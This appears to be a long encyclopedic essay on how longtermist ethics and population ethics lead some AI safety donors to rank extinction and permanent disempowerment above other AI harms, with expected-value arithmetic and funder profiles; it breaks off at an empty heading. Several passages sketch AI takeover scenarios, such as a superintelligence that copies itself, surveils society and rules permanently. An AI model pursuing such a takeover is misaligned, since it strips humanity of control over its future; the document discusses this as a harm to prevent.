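# Longtermist ethics and the ranking of extinction above other AI harms in safety funding

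## The harms being ranked and the donors who rank them

AI safety is the field of technical research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Foundations and wealthy individuals have paid for much of it, and some of the largest donors rank human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, far above any other harm AI might do. Part of the reasoning behind that ranking comes from longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. If most of the people who could ever live are still unborn, an event that prevents their lives is far worse than a disaster from which humanity recovers. Critics dispute almost every step in the argument from longtermism to funding decisions. Some supporters of the same funding answer that it can be justified without longtermism, because AI endangers people alive today.

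### Four classes of harm

Extinction is the easiest of these harms to picture. An AI system more capable than its makers pursues a goal they did not intend, and kills everyone because it expects people to interfere. *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015) quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought that people in stocked bunkers could outlast a pandemic or a nuclear winter, but that a hostile superintelligence could search for the bunkers.

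Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control over their future for good. AI systems might run the factories, armies and courts, while the humans they keep alive can never overrule them or switch them off. Some humans could also hold this kind of power over the rest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of AI dangers from the French Center for AI Safety, lists a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove.

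A non-existential catastrophe is a global disaster from which humanity eventually recovers. For example, a terrorist group might use an AI model to design a pathogen that kills a billion people, and the survivors' descendants might rebuild their cities and sciences over the next two centuries.

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as when a bank's software turns down loan applicants because of bias in the records it learned from. Grey and Segerie cite the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, including car crashes, leaks of personal data and discrimination in hiring.

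These classes sort harms by how bad the outcome is, and one technology can lead to harms in several classes. Prisons in the United States already use AI to monitor inmates' phone calls. A government could use AI surveillance to hold hundreds of millions of people under authoritarian control, and if the tools made that control global and permanent, the harm would move up another class. A grant to study AI surveillance could therefore address harms at the near end of the scale, the distant end, or both.

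### What counts as existential

The vocabulary dates from 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished "endurable" risks from "terminal" ones in *Existential Risks*. An endurable risk may cause great destruction, but its victims can recover or find ways to cope, while a terminal risk annihilates them or cripples them irreversibly. Writers now mostly use a later wording. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". *The Precipice* (Ord 2020), the book that brought the subject to a wide readership, defines existential risks more briefly as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

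Both definitions put some outcomes with survivors in the same category as extinction, and they do so on purpose. Bostrom plots risks on a grid. One axis is scope, from a single person up to nearly all future generations, and the other is severity, from barely noticeable through endurable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. Existential risks occupy the corner where both are at their maximum. Extinction sits there, and so do three other outcomes that Bostrom considers comparably serious:

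- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the technology it could have had;
- flawed realization, in which it reaches that technology but gets only a small part of the possible value from it, with no way to put this right;
- subsequent ruination, in which a good start later goes irreversibly wrong.

Disempowerment by AI would usually count as a flawed realization. Ord sorts the outcomes differently, into worlds without humans, worlds without civilization, and worlds where civilization is intact but stuck in a terrible form. Disempowerment belongs in the last group.

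Neither definition mentions human control. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the biological species, so being displaced by AI successors who went on to live very good lives might not count as a catastrophe at all. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) argues that even a takeover by machines that feel nothing need not qualify if they go on to create great numbers of other beings whose lives go well. Grouping disempowerment with extinction therefore assumes that a future outside human control would be a poor one. Greaves also observes that some people who doubt that extinction would be very bad would still count a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe of this size.

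The loss need not be total or sudden. Ord leaves the threshold vague but requires that very little of the potential remain, according to a review of the definitions for the research group Convergence Analysis. The review also includes AI researcher Paul Christiano's description of a world that slips out of human control without any moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Both definitions exclude a disaster that kills billions and then ends. Ord sets aside "new dark ages", though they would be terrible. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a catastrophe is not existential if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. They cite Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5% and the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand. On those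 figures, roughly 49 of every 50 such wars would not destroy humanity's long-term potential, although Shulman and Thornley assume that each would kill at least 5 billion people.

"Global catastrophe" is a looser term, and people define it very differently. Shulman and Thornley require 5 billion deaths. Grey and Segerie require only that a harm affect about a tenth of the world's population across a wide area, and they include mass unemployment and the collapse of financial systems, which might kill few people directly. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving, used long-term effects instead of a death toll. Beckstead, who worked there in 2015, gives its definition at the time as risks bad enough to alter humanity's very long-term course for the worse, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction. A donor who reports spending on "global catastrophic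 risks" may thus be paying to prevent extinction, a bad pandemic, or both.

All of these definitions are hard to apply because they depend on whether a loss turns out to be permanent. As Greaves notes, an observer who has just watched a dictatorship seize the whole world cannot be sure that it will last. If it falls after fifty years, then by these definitions no existential catastrophe took place. Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe by the drop in expected value when it happens.

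### Expected value and the basis point

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Donors who work on rare disasters need a measure like this because nearly all of their grants will not visibly prevent anything. They often state a grant's benefit as the number of basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, by which it cuts the probability of existential catastrophe. A fall from 10% to 9.99%, for example, is one basis point.

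Take a programme that lowers the chance of human extinction by one basis point. About 8 billion people are alive, so among them it saves, in expectation,

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 lives.

Now take a programme at the same price that lowers the chance of a recoverable pandemic, one that would kill a billion people, by ten basis points:

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 lives.

The pandemic programme is the better use of money if only people alive now count, but the extinction programme is far better if people who would be born later count too, because extinction would prevent all of their lives and the pandemic would not. With the same probabilities, the ranking depends on whether one accepts the total view, on which adding happy people makes the world better, or a person-affecting view, on which failing to create them is no loss in itself.

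Absolute and relative cuts in risk are easy to confuse. Ord estimated the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%, the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI and a 20% chance that it would end in existential catastrophe. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so his estimate equals 1,000 basis points, and work that removed a hundredth of the risk would lower it by ten basis points, not one.

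No one can measure these probabilities the way an insurer measures the risk of fire. No event has met Shulman and Thornley's definition of a global catastrophe, so they rely on near misses, statistical models, trends in technology and other people's published estimates. Bostrom takes the relevant probability to be the degree of belief an ideally reasonable observer would have given current evidence. In practice, a claim that a grant "buys" two basis points is the judgement of whoever made the estimate, and another careful person might give a figure ten times higher or lower.

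### Longtermism, strong longtermism and a prediction

Moderate longtermism is the view that the long-term future is one key priority among others, so a moderate longtermist can consistently split a budget between malaria nets and AI safety. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices. Its best-known defenders are the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. A strong longtermist has a much harder time justifying spending on nets, unless the nets also help people centuries from now.

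Neither view includes a forecast about AI. The claim that AI might kill everyone within a few decades is a prediction, and it can alarm people who have never thought about the distant future and only want to see their children grow up. A strong longtermist also need not prioritize AI, and one who thinks it poses little danger might spend everything on preventing engineered pandemics or improving political institutions.

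Public arguments usually present the ethics and the prediction together. Ord's book combines a high estimate of the risk with a picture of a future that could last for trillions of years, and a reader who accepts both has no need to ask which one supports the conclusion. Shulman and Thornley separate the two in a chapter for the volume *Essays on Longtermism*. They say that many people do not share the longtermist argument's assumption that losing all future generations would be an enormous moral loss in itself. They also say the argument would justify too much, including extreme sacrifices by people now alive for minuscule reductions in risk. They hold that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the present generation, already supports spending far more to prevent catastrophe than governments now do.

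That argument supports spending more, but it is less clear that it also supports ranking extinction so far above every other harm. If only deaths among the living count, the extinction of 8 billion people is 1.6 times as bad as a catastrophe that kills 5 billion. A ratio of that size can affect marginal budget decisions, but longtermists see a far larger difference between the two.

### The donors

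Several of the donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement Ord helped start, whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Like many in the movement, Ord worked first on global poverty and came to existential risk later and, by his account, reluctantly.

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna and Moskovitz remain its main funders, and Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an account of a conversation with Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it began working on AI safety in 2015, seven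 years before the release of ChatGPT. It also funds malaria vaccines, the removal of lead from paint and spices, and campaigns for farm animals, so its budget as a whole does not show a commitment to strong longtermism.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The FTX Future Fund was the openly longtermist venture of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Beckstead ran it from its launch in February 2022 until it collapsed with the exchange that November.

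The Long-Term Future Fund pooled money from many donors and made more than 820 grants from 2017 on, most of them small and speculative. It closed in August 2026, when its managers stepped back. EA Funds, the organization that housed it, has opened a separate Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and covers much the same areas.

Staff of AI companies may soon give more than some of these donors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and many employees are now rich enough to make large gifts of their own. However, many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the company's filing describes the founders' pledge as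 voluntary and revocable, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. It is also unclear which causes the money will support. The philosopher Peter Singer hopes that much of it will go to people in extreme poverty, while Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, whose forecast EA Funds cites, expects much of the early spending to go towards a safe transition to advanced AI.

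The successor to the Long-Term Future Fund no longer has the long-term future in its name. On its donation page, *Transformative AI Fund*, EA Funds advises people to give elsewhere if they doubt that AI will transform the world or that it poses significant risks. It gives no such advice to people who doubt that unborn generations matter. Did longtermist ethics lead these donors to rank extinction above other harms, or would they have done so based on their forecasts about AI alone? Whatever the ranking's origin, would someone who counts only people alive today still put extinction first?

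## How the size of the future makes extinction the worst outcome

The argument for putting extinction first goes back to a thought experiment in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's population and one that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he held that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

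Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more, but those 80 million could have descendants. Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is a few thousand years old. Parfit wrote that if all of that possible history were a single day, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second.

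Parfit gave two reasons why losing the future would be so bad. In the book's closing section, *How both human history, and the history of ethics, may be just beginning* (Parfit, 1984), he mentions the happiness that future people would have enjoyed, and the sciences, the arts and moral progress, whose highest achievements probably lie ahead. Only the happiness grows in proportion to the number of people, and it is the part that longtermists include in their calculations. Someone who cares mainly about human achievement can agree with Parfit that a war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99% of people, without counting trillions of future lives. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that philosophers still disagree about why extinction is so much worse than the deaths it involves. Even without extinction, billions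 of people will die, many of them horribly and too early, but others will outlive them.

Parfit seems to have been right that most people do not think extinction uniquely bad. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They wanted to prevent extinction, but most did not think it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allows recovery. More of them thought extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked 251 Americans to rank eight public priorities. Preventing extinction came sixth on average, just behind law and order and ahead of better transport. In another experiment in the same paper, a short course in expected value did not lead people to rank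 it higher.

Longtermists have an explanation for this. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, points to well-known biases: people respond weakly to the number of victims, neglect small changes in probability, and care less about harms that are distant or statistical. All of these would lead them to undervalue the far future. These biases are a reason to distrust the common view, but they do not show that the longtermist view is correct. Judging that requires looking at the argument itself.

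### Bostrom's numbers and his rule

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by asking how much humanity loses by being slow to settle space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10 trillion (10¹³) stars. Bostrom supposed that an advanced civilization could draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. On those figures, the supercluster could hold 10³⁸ minds at once, so each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ every second. If one leaves out digital minds and allows 10 billion biological humans per star, the loss is still more than 10 trillion potential lives a second.

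Bostrom took this as a reason to prioritize reducing existential risk, although it seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas nothing people do now is likely to hasten or delay the settlement of space by more than some decades. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least that long. A utilitarian should therefore put safety ahead of speed wherever they conflict. According to a wiki entry on *Astronomical waste*, later writers usually use the term for the loss from never expanding at all, which is larger than the loss from delay.

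Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom made the same point with a much smaller number. Suppose humans never leave Earth, and a billion of them live on it at any one time for a billion years. That makes about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point then has the same expected value as saving 100 million lives:

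0.00000001 × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸.

Bostrom derived from this a rule he called "maxipok", which tells altruists to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it only as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims, and defended it partly by arguing that impartial altruism is too scarce to use on projects that do much less good. Maxipok differs from the better-known rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. In Bostrom's example, people who followed that rule would throw a party, because extinction is always possible and they would have to plan as if it were coming.

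In maxipok, "OK" covers a wide range of outcomes, including Parfit's war with survivors if the survivors eventually rebuild. A funder who applied maxipok literally would pay to prevent that war only to the extent that it made extinction or permanent collapse more likely. Bostrom had already taken this long view in 2002, when he called the worst wars and epidemics of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He added that a catastrophe people can endure may still be horrible, and that he did not mean it was acceptable.

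### Beckstead's sum over centuries

Beckstead's doctoral thesis, written nine years before he ran the FTX Future Fund, sets out the assumptions more fully. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, and if it does, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. Some actions people could take now would improve the future's long-run course by an amount that is not ridiculously small, and one part in a million would be enough. Beckstead therefore concludes that doing what is best for that long-run course matters most from a global perspective.

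To put numbers on this, he gives humanity a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. If it gets that far, he gives it a further 1% chance of spreading to other stars and surviving for 100 trillion years, until the last of them burn out. That gives an expected future of

0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years.

Lowering existential risk by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. If overcoming poverty and disease worldwide made this century twice as good as it would have been, that would be worth one extra century, so the tiny reduction in risk is about 100 times better.

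To add up centuries this way, Beckstead has to assume that the value of one century does not depend on how the others went. He imagines world leaders who decide to build an asteroid defence for the sake of future generations, then learn that life on Earth was planted by an older civilization, now out of reach, whose many members had wonderful lives. It would be strange for the leaders to lose interest in the defence because the universe had already contained so much happiness. He also assumes that a century of good lives is better than an empty one, and that a one-in-a-million chance of a benefit is worth a millionth of the benefit.

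His remaining assumption is that it does not matter when a benefit comes, and he supports it with a case from Parfit. Someone buries broken glass in a wood, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. An economist who discounted wellbeing by 5% a year would count the earlier injury as more than a hundred times worse, though the child suffers the same in both cases.

Beckstead did not accept maxipok. A lasting improvement in social norms or political systems might make the whole future a thousandth better without preventing any catastrophe, and it might be much easier to bring about. He called such shifts "trajectory changes" and treated preventing extinction as an extreme example. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also proposes work on making good futures better, to complement the prevailing focus on avoiding futures of roughly zero value. Beckstead wrote that he did not have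 great confidence in his thesis, but thought it could well be true and deserved more attention than it got.

### Comparing a cut in risk with lives saved now

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare the benefits of protecting the far future with those of the best ordinary use of donations they could find good evidence for. GiveWell estimates that insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. If some way of protecting the far future does many times more good with the same money, donors should choose where to give based on the effects on the far future.

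The calculation is the same for every risk they consider:

expected benefit = reduction in the probability of catastrophe × value of the future it would destroy.

They measure the value of the future in lives and give three estimates of how many to expect. The "restricted" estimate is 10¹⁴, which assumes 10 billion lives per century for a million years, all on Earth. The "low" estimate is 10¹⁸, which one could reach by assuming a one-in-a-billion chance that people settle the whole solar system. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, but they think the true expectation is higher, because even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with biological humans would add 10³² lives to it.

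For AI they start from surveys in which experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 1% to 10%. To be conservative they assume 0.1% over the coming century, and they suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. The billion dollars then lowers the risk by

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or a tenth of a basis point. There are 10 million hundreds in a billion, so each $100 lowers the risk by 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. On the low estimate of the future, that is worth

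10⁻¹² × 10¹⁸ = 1,000,000 lives,

which is 40 million times as good as bednets. On the main estimate it is worth a trillion lives, and the ratio is 40 trillion.

They make similar calculations for pandemics and for asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide. The table gives the expected number of lives for each $100.

| Use of $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
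|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets, counting only lives saved now | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the first two columns, every kind of long-term spending does more good than bednets. In the last column, where humanity stays on Earth for a million years, bednets do much more good than asteroid detection and slightly more than pandemic prevention. Only AI safety still does more good than bednets, and it has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much risk a dollar of AI safety work removes. A reader who distrusts large numbers about space settlement therefore has to base the case for long-term spending on a guess about the effects of AI safety research.

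The guess could be far too high without changing the result. On the restricted estimate, AI safety work matches bednets if $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 400 million, and Greaves and MacAskill assume one in 100,000. They say their argument fails if the future holds only 10¹⁴ lives, the risk from AI is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. In that case, $100 saves 0.001 lives, which is fewer than bednets would save. They consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable, but acknowledge that the point is contentious. Other critics point to later risks, or object to the use of tiny probabilities or to the idea that anyone can predict such distant effects.

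The figures are for the next dollar donated, at a time when few others were giving. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill could name only one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year on that risk. They were not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, think the standard argument supports only the modest conclusion that philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to a few technological risks. The argument leaves open the possibility that the case for spending more would end once the world spent 2% of its income on those risks.

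### Why a survivable disaster counts for so much less

The same arithmetic applies to Parfit's two wars. The restricted estimate assumes that humanity has a million years on Earth at a steady population. If the survivors of the war that kills 99% of people needed 1,000 years to rebuild, humanity would lose 0.1% of its future, even if those years were worth nothing. Extinction would lose all of it and so would be about 1,000 times as bad, whereas it is only about 1% worse if we count only deaths among the living.

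The difference in how bad the two wars are depends on humanity having a long future to lose. If some other disaster were certain to wipe out humanity within two centuries, the survivors would never fully recover, and the two wars would be almost equally bad.

The argument also requires the future to be good on average. Greaves and MacAskill assume that future people's welfare will be significantly positive. Bostrom thought this a modest assumption, since most people consider present lives worth living and a civilization able to settle the galaxies could presumably do at least as well. But if most future lives were miserable, extinction would prevent more suffering than happiness, and a pure utilitarian would have no reason to fear the loss of the future.

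Recovery matters just as much. If a war that killed 99% of people left survivors who could never rebuild, Bostrom would classify it as permanent stagnation, and it would rank alongside extinction. Even a modest chance of that would greatly increase the war's expected harm, so the low ranking of survivable disasters depends partly on the prediction that people will recover from them.

The calculation also counts each additional good life as a gain, which people who hold a person-affecting view deny. And it gives a life in the year 50,000 the same weight as a life today. Greaves and MacAskill call this last assumption nearly essential, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a donor discounts wellbeing by 1% a year simply because it comes later. At 10 billion lives per century, or 100 million a year, an endless human future is then worth

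100,000,000 ÷ 0.01 = 10 billion lives,

about as much as a single century without discounting. On that figure $100 of AI safety work is worth 0.01 lives, less than half as much as bednets. Almost all moral philosophers reject discounting of this kind, according to Greaves and MacAskill, but economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists in the subject, 38% agreed with a zero rate.

### Lasting states

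The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. A new road may matter a great deal for fifty years and then make no foreseeable difference. If all effects were like this, the size of the far future would have no bearing on how to spend money now. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the idea of a persistent state, a condition that can be expected to last for an extremely long time once the world enters it. If two such states differ in value, and the world has not yet settled into either, then even a small change in the odds between them has effects that do not fade.

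Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, because an extinct species does not come back. Greaves and Tarsney also count humanity's survival as a persistent state, since they expect people to last a very long time if they get through the present dangers. They think this permanence makes existential risk an exception to the usual hopelessness of trying to steer the distant future. Most other ways of improving the distant future depend on long and speculative chains of cause and effect.

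Permanent disempowerment qualifies for a different reason, which is that a superintelligent AI could rule for as long as civilization lasts. Human dictators die, and their successors quarrel or change course, but a superintelligent AI could copy itself without limit, watch every part of society and never grow old. It could seize power itself or, as Greaves and MacAskill also imagine, inherit it from a dictator who had built it to share his goals.

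A future in which AI has disempowered humanity might still contain enormous numbers of people or conscious machines. Their lives would be worse, but the loss can be partial. In the formula, a takeover that left the future half as good as it would have been counts as half as bad as extinction, while one that filled the future with suffering counts as worse than extinction. Including disempowerment also makes the argument less dependent on the total view, because large numbers of people will exist either way and only the quality of their lives is at stake.

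Compared with the size of the future, present harms count for very little. Greaves and Tarsney say that the next century accounts for about 0.000001% or less of what an existential catastrophe would destroy. That seems too low, because their total is 10¹⁶ lives and some 10 billion people will live in the coming century, which makes the share 0.0001%. But that is still only one part in a million, and it includes everything AI does to people over the next hundred years. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, one dollar of AI safety work is worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive. The near-term benefits of a programme that ended discrimination in lending or stopped AI fraud altogether could not match that. Greaves and MacAskill say only that the long-term benefits are many times larger, not that the near-term ones are small.

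Beckstead describes how accepting the argument changed his priorities. He thought the suffering of animals on factory farms was extremely important by ordinary standards, but he believed that reducing it would do very little to shape the far future, so he ranked it much lower than before relative to other causes.

A present harm can regain priority if it affects which lasting state the world ends up in. AI surveillance, for example, might make a permanent dictatorship more likely. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that better education and better-run institutions might lower existential risk indirectly, by producing voters and officials who take it more seriously. A biased lending program has no obvious effect of this kind. Before fixing it could compete for the same funding, a longtermist would have to show that the fix also improved the control of more powerful systems or changed the values and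 laws that future generations inherit.

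## Whether people who never exist count as a loss

Suppose a couple decide not to have a child because they expect to be happier without one. Most people think they do nothing wrong, and few would say that the child's likely happiness gave them a reason to have the child. The philosopher John Broome uses this case to introduce what he calls the intuition of neutrality. According to *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, this is the idea that adding a person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad if their wellbeing falls within some range.

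Longtermists who put extinction first have to reject or find a way around the intuition that adding happy people is neutral. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate is that 10¹⁴ people have yet to live. With 8 billion alive now, future people account for more than 99.99% of the lives at stake. If the intuition is right, less than 0.01% of the loss remains. *Extinction risk and population ethics* (Greaves, 2016) calls the two resulting attitudes to extinction "dismissive" and "serious", and defends the serious one.

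### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the lifetime wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. A life adds to the sum if it is worth living and subtracts from it if it is not. Extra wellbeing counts the same whether it goes to someone who already exists or to someone new.

The best-known objection is Parfit's repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion. Two trillion people at 1 each, with lives barely worth living, have a total of 2 trillion, so the second world counts as better. Parfit pictured its inhabitants never suffering but having nothing except muzak and potatoes.

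AI could make such a world possible, because software minds would be easy to copy. Mogensen discusses a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson in which copies of human minds do most of the work and many last only minutes or hours. On the total view, if those brief lives are slightly good, enough of them would make that future better than one full of flourishing humans. The view also implies that human control is worth keeping only if it leads to more wellbeing.

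One way to avoid the conclusion is to rank higher goods, such as understanding, above simple pleasures, so that any difference in the higher goods settles the comparison. No number of lives with only simple pleasures could then outweigh a single life with higher goods. Mogensen points out that, under the same rule, one such life could justify any number of lives that are slightly worse than nothing, perhaps including those of factory-farmed chickens.

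Other defenders of the total view accept the conclusion and argue that the alternatives are no better. Philosophers have proved several impossibility theorems, each showing that no theory can satisfy all of a particular set of plausible conditions. Greaves writes in *Population axiology* that every existing theory faces serious objections, and that choosing one seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up.

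Broome also argues that a new happy life cannot be worth exactly zero. Suppose a world contains one person, whose wellbeing is 5. If adding a second person makes no difference to the world's value, then the world is equally good whether that person is added at 5, added at 6, or not added at all. But adding the person at 6 is plainly better than adding them at 5. People who want to keep the intuition of neutrality therefore have to say that the larger and smaller worlds cannot be ranked against each other.

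### Person-affecting views and the non-identity problem

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, because they lose the rest of their lives. But it leaves nobody who would have been born later worse off, because those people never exist. The view implies that there would be little to regret if everyone became infertile and lived out a comfortable old age.

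On a person-affecting view, permanent disempowerment still looks terrible, since large numbers of people will exist either way and how much worse they live seems to count.

However, this argument runs into the non-identity problem. Who exists depends on which egg and sperm combine, and therefore on when people meet and conceive. An AI takeover would change this timing for almost everyone, and within a few generations none of the people who would otherwise have lived would exist. A woman born under AI rule in 2300 would never have existed without the takeover, so if her life is worth living, the takeover has not made her worse off.

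A narrow person-affecting view compares only how each particular person fares, so on this view the takeover is bad for people alive at the time and for hardly anyone after them. Greaves and MacAskill think this makes narrow views implausible. A wide view pairs each person in the smaller population with a counterpart in the larger one and compares how the two fare. A woman living under the takeover in 2300 is worse off than whoever would have lived in her place, so disempowerment remains terrible for as long as it lasts.

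Even a wide view covers only as many people as survive. If the AI rulers kept a million humans per century instead of 10 billion, 9,999 of every 10,000 lives would never exist, and their absence would not count as a loss on this view.

*Reasons and Reproduction* describes a compromise, the two-tier view, which holds that there is some reason to create a happy person, but a weaker one than there is to benefit someone who exists. These weaker reasons can still outweigh the stronger ones if there are enough future people. For example, 10¹⁴ future people would outweigh the 8 billion alive today unless each future life counted for less than 1/12,500 as much as a present one.

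### Happy lives and miserable lives

Person-affecting reasoning also has trouble with miserable lives. It implies that a child certain to live in constant agony would not be worse off than if she had never existed, so creating her would harm no one. In *Population ethics and existential risk*, an appendix to *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) objects to person-affecting views partly because of what they imply about avoiding terrible lives. Many people who like these views therefore accept an asymmetry in which creating a miserable life makes the world worse, but creating a happy one does not make it better.

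The asymmetry seems to make extinction desirable. If one in a thousand of the 10¹⁴ people to come has a dreadful life, that is 100 billion dreadful lives, and the happiness of everyone else does not offset them. The philosopher Nils Holtug argued similarly that, given the asymmetry, it would be better for humanity to stop having children.

Mogensen thinks this argument fails because it assumes that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. He uses three worlds to show why people who accept the asymmetry should reject that assumption:

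- World A contains one person, at 5.
- World B contains the same person at 5 and a second person at 1.
- World C contains both people, each at 4.

If adding the second person is neutral, B is not worse than A. C is better than B, since it has more wellbeing and shares it equally. So C cannot be worse than A, even though the first person has one unit less wellbeing in C and the only other change, adding the second person, was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out bad things.

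Greedy neutrality can also cancel out good things. Suppose instead that the first person has 6 and the second has 1 in B, and both have 5 in C. C is not better than A, because it only adds a person. But C is better than B, so B cannot be better than A, even though the first person is better off in B. Similarly, keeping 8 billion people alive is good for them, but it also leads to vast numbers of new people, and the neutrality of adding them could cancel the gain. Extinction might then be no worse than survival, even though it kills everyone.

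Broome rejects the intuition of neutrality because of its greediness, while Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, keeps the intuition and accepts the greediness. Jeff McMahan, who named the asymmetry, has tried to explain why extinction still seems the worst outcome. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, argues that his explanation needs a further point that he has not established.

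### Critical levels, averages and suffering

On critical-level views, each life counts for its wellbeing minus a fixed amount. If the critical level is 3, a long life worth 10 counts for 7, while two shorter lives worth 5 each count for only 4 between them. A high enough level avoids the repugnant conclusion, because lives barely worth living count against a world. But it also implies that a person who is glad to be alive may have made the world worse by being born. Mogensen suspects that most wild animals fall below any level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, and he thinks Hanson's short-lived copies would too. Whether extinction is a disaster or an improvement on these views depends on whether most future lives would be above or below the critical level.

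The average view judges outcomes by wellbeing per person. Greaves and Ord say in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that, on this view, the continuation of humanity is a matter of relative indifference. Few population ethicists accept the average view, because it implies that if everyone were in agony, creating more people in slightly milder agony would be good.

The indifference may also disappear if we count other beings. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) shows that if enough beings exist whom our choices do not affect, the average view gives much the same results as a critical-level view, with the level set at those beings' average wellbeing. Most creatures that have ever lived were wild animals. If their lives were bad on average, the level is below zero, and nearly any human future would raise the average.

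Suffering-focused views give most or all of the weight to preventing misery. The extreme version is negative utilitarianism, in which no amount of happiness can make up for suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that a negative utilitarian ought to welcome a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly. Few philosophers now hold the extreme version, but many accept that suffering is especially urgent, and some longtermists treat preventing extreme future suffering as a separate funding priority. Even a negative utilitarian need not welcome human extinction, because wild animals would go on suffering, and an AI that killed everyone might create minds that suffer too.

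### Three disasters on one scale

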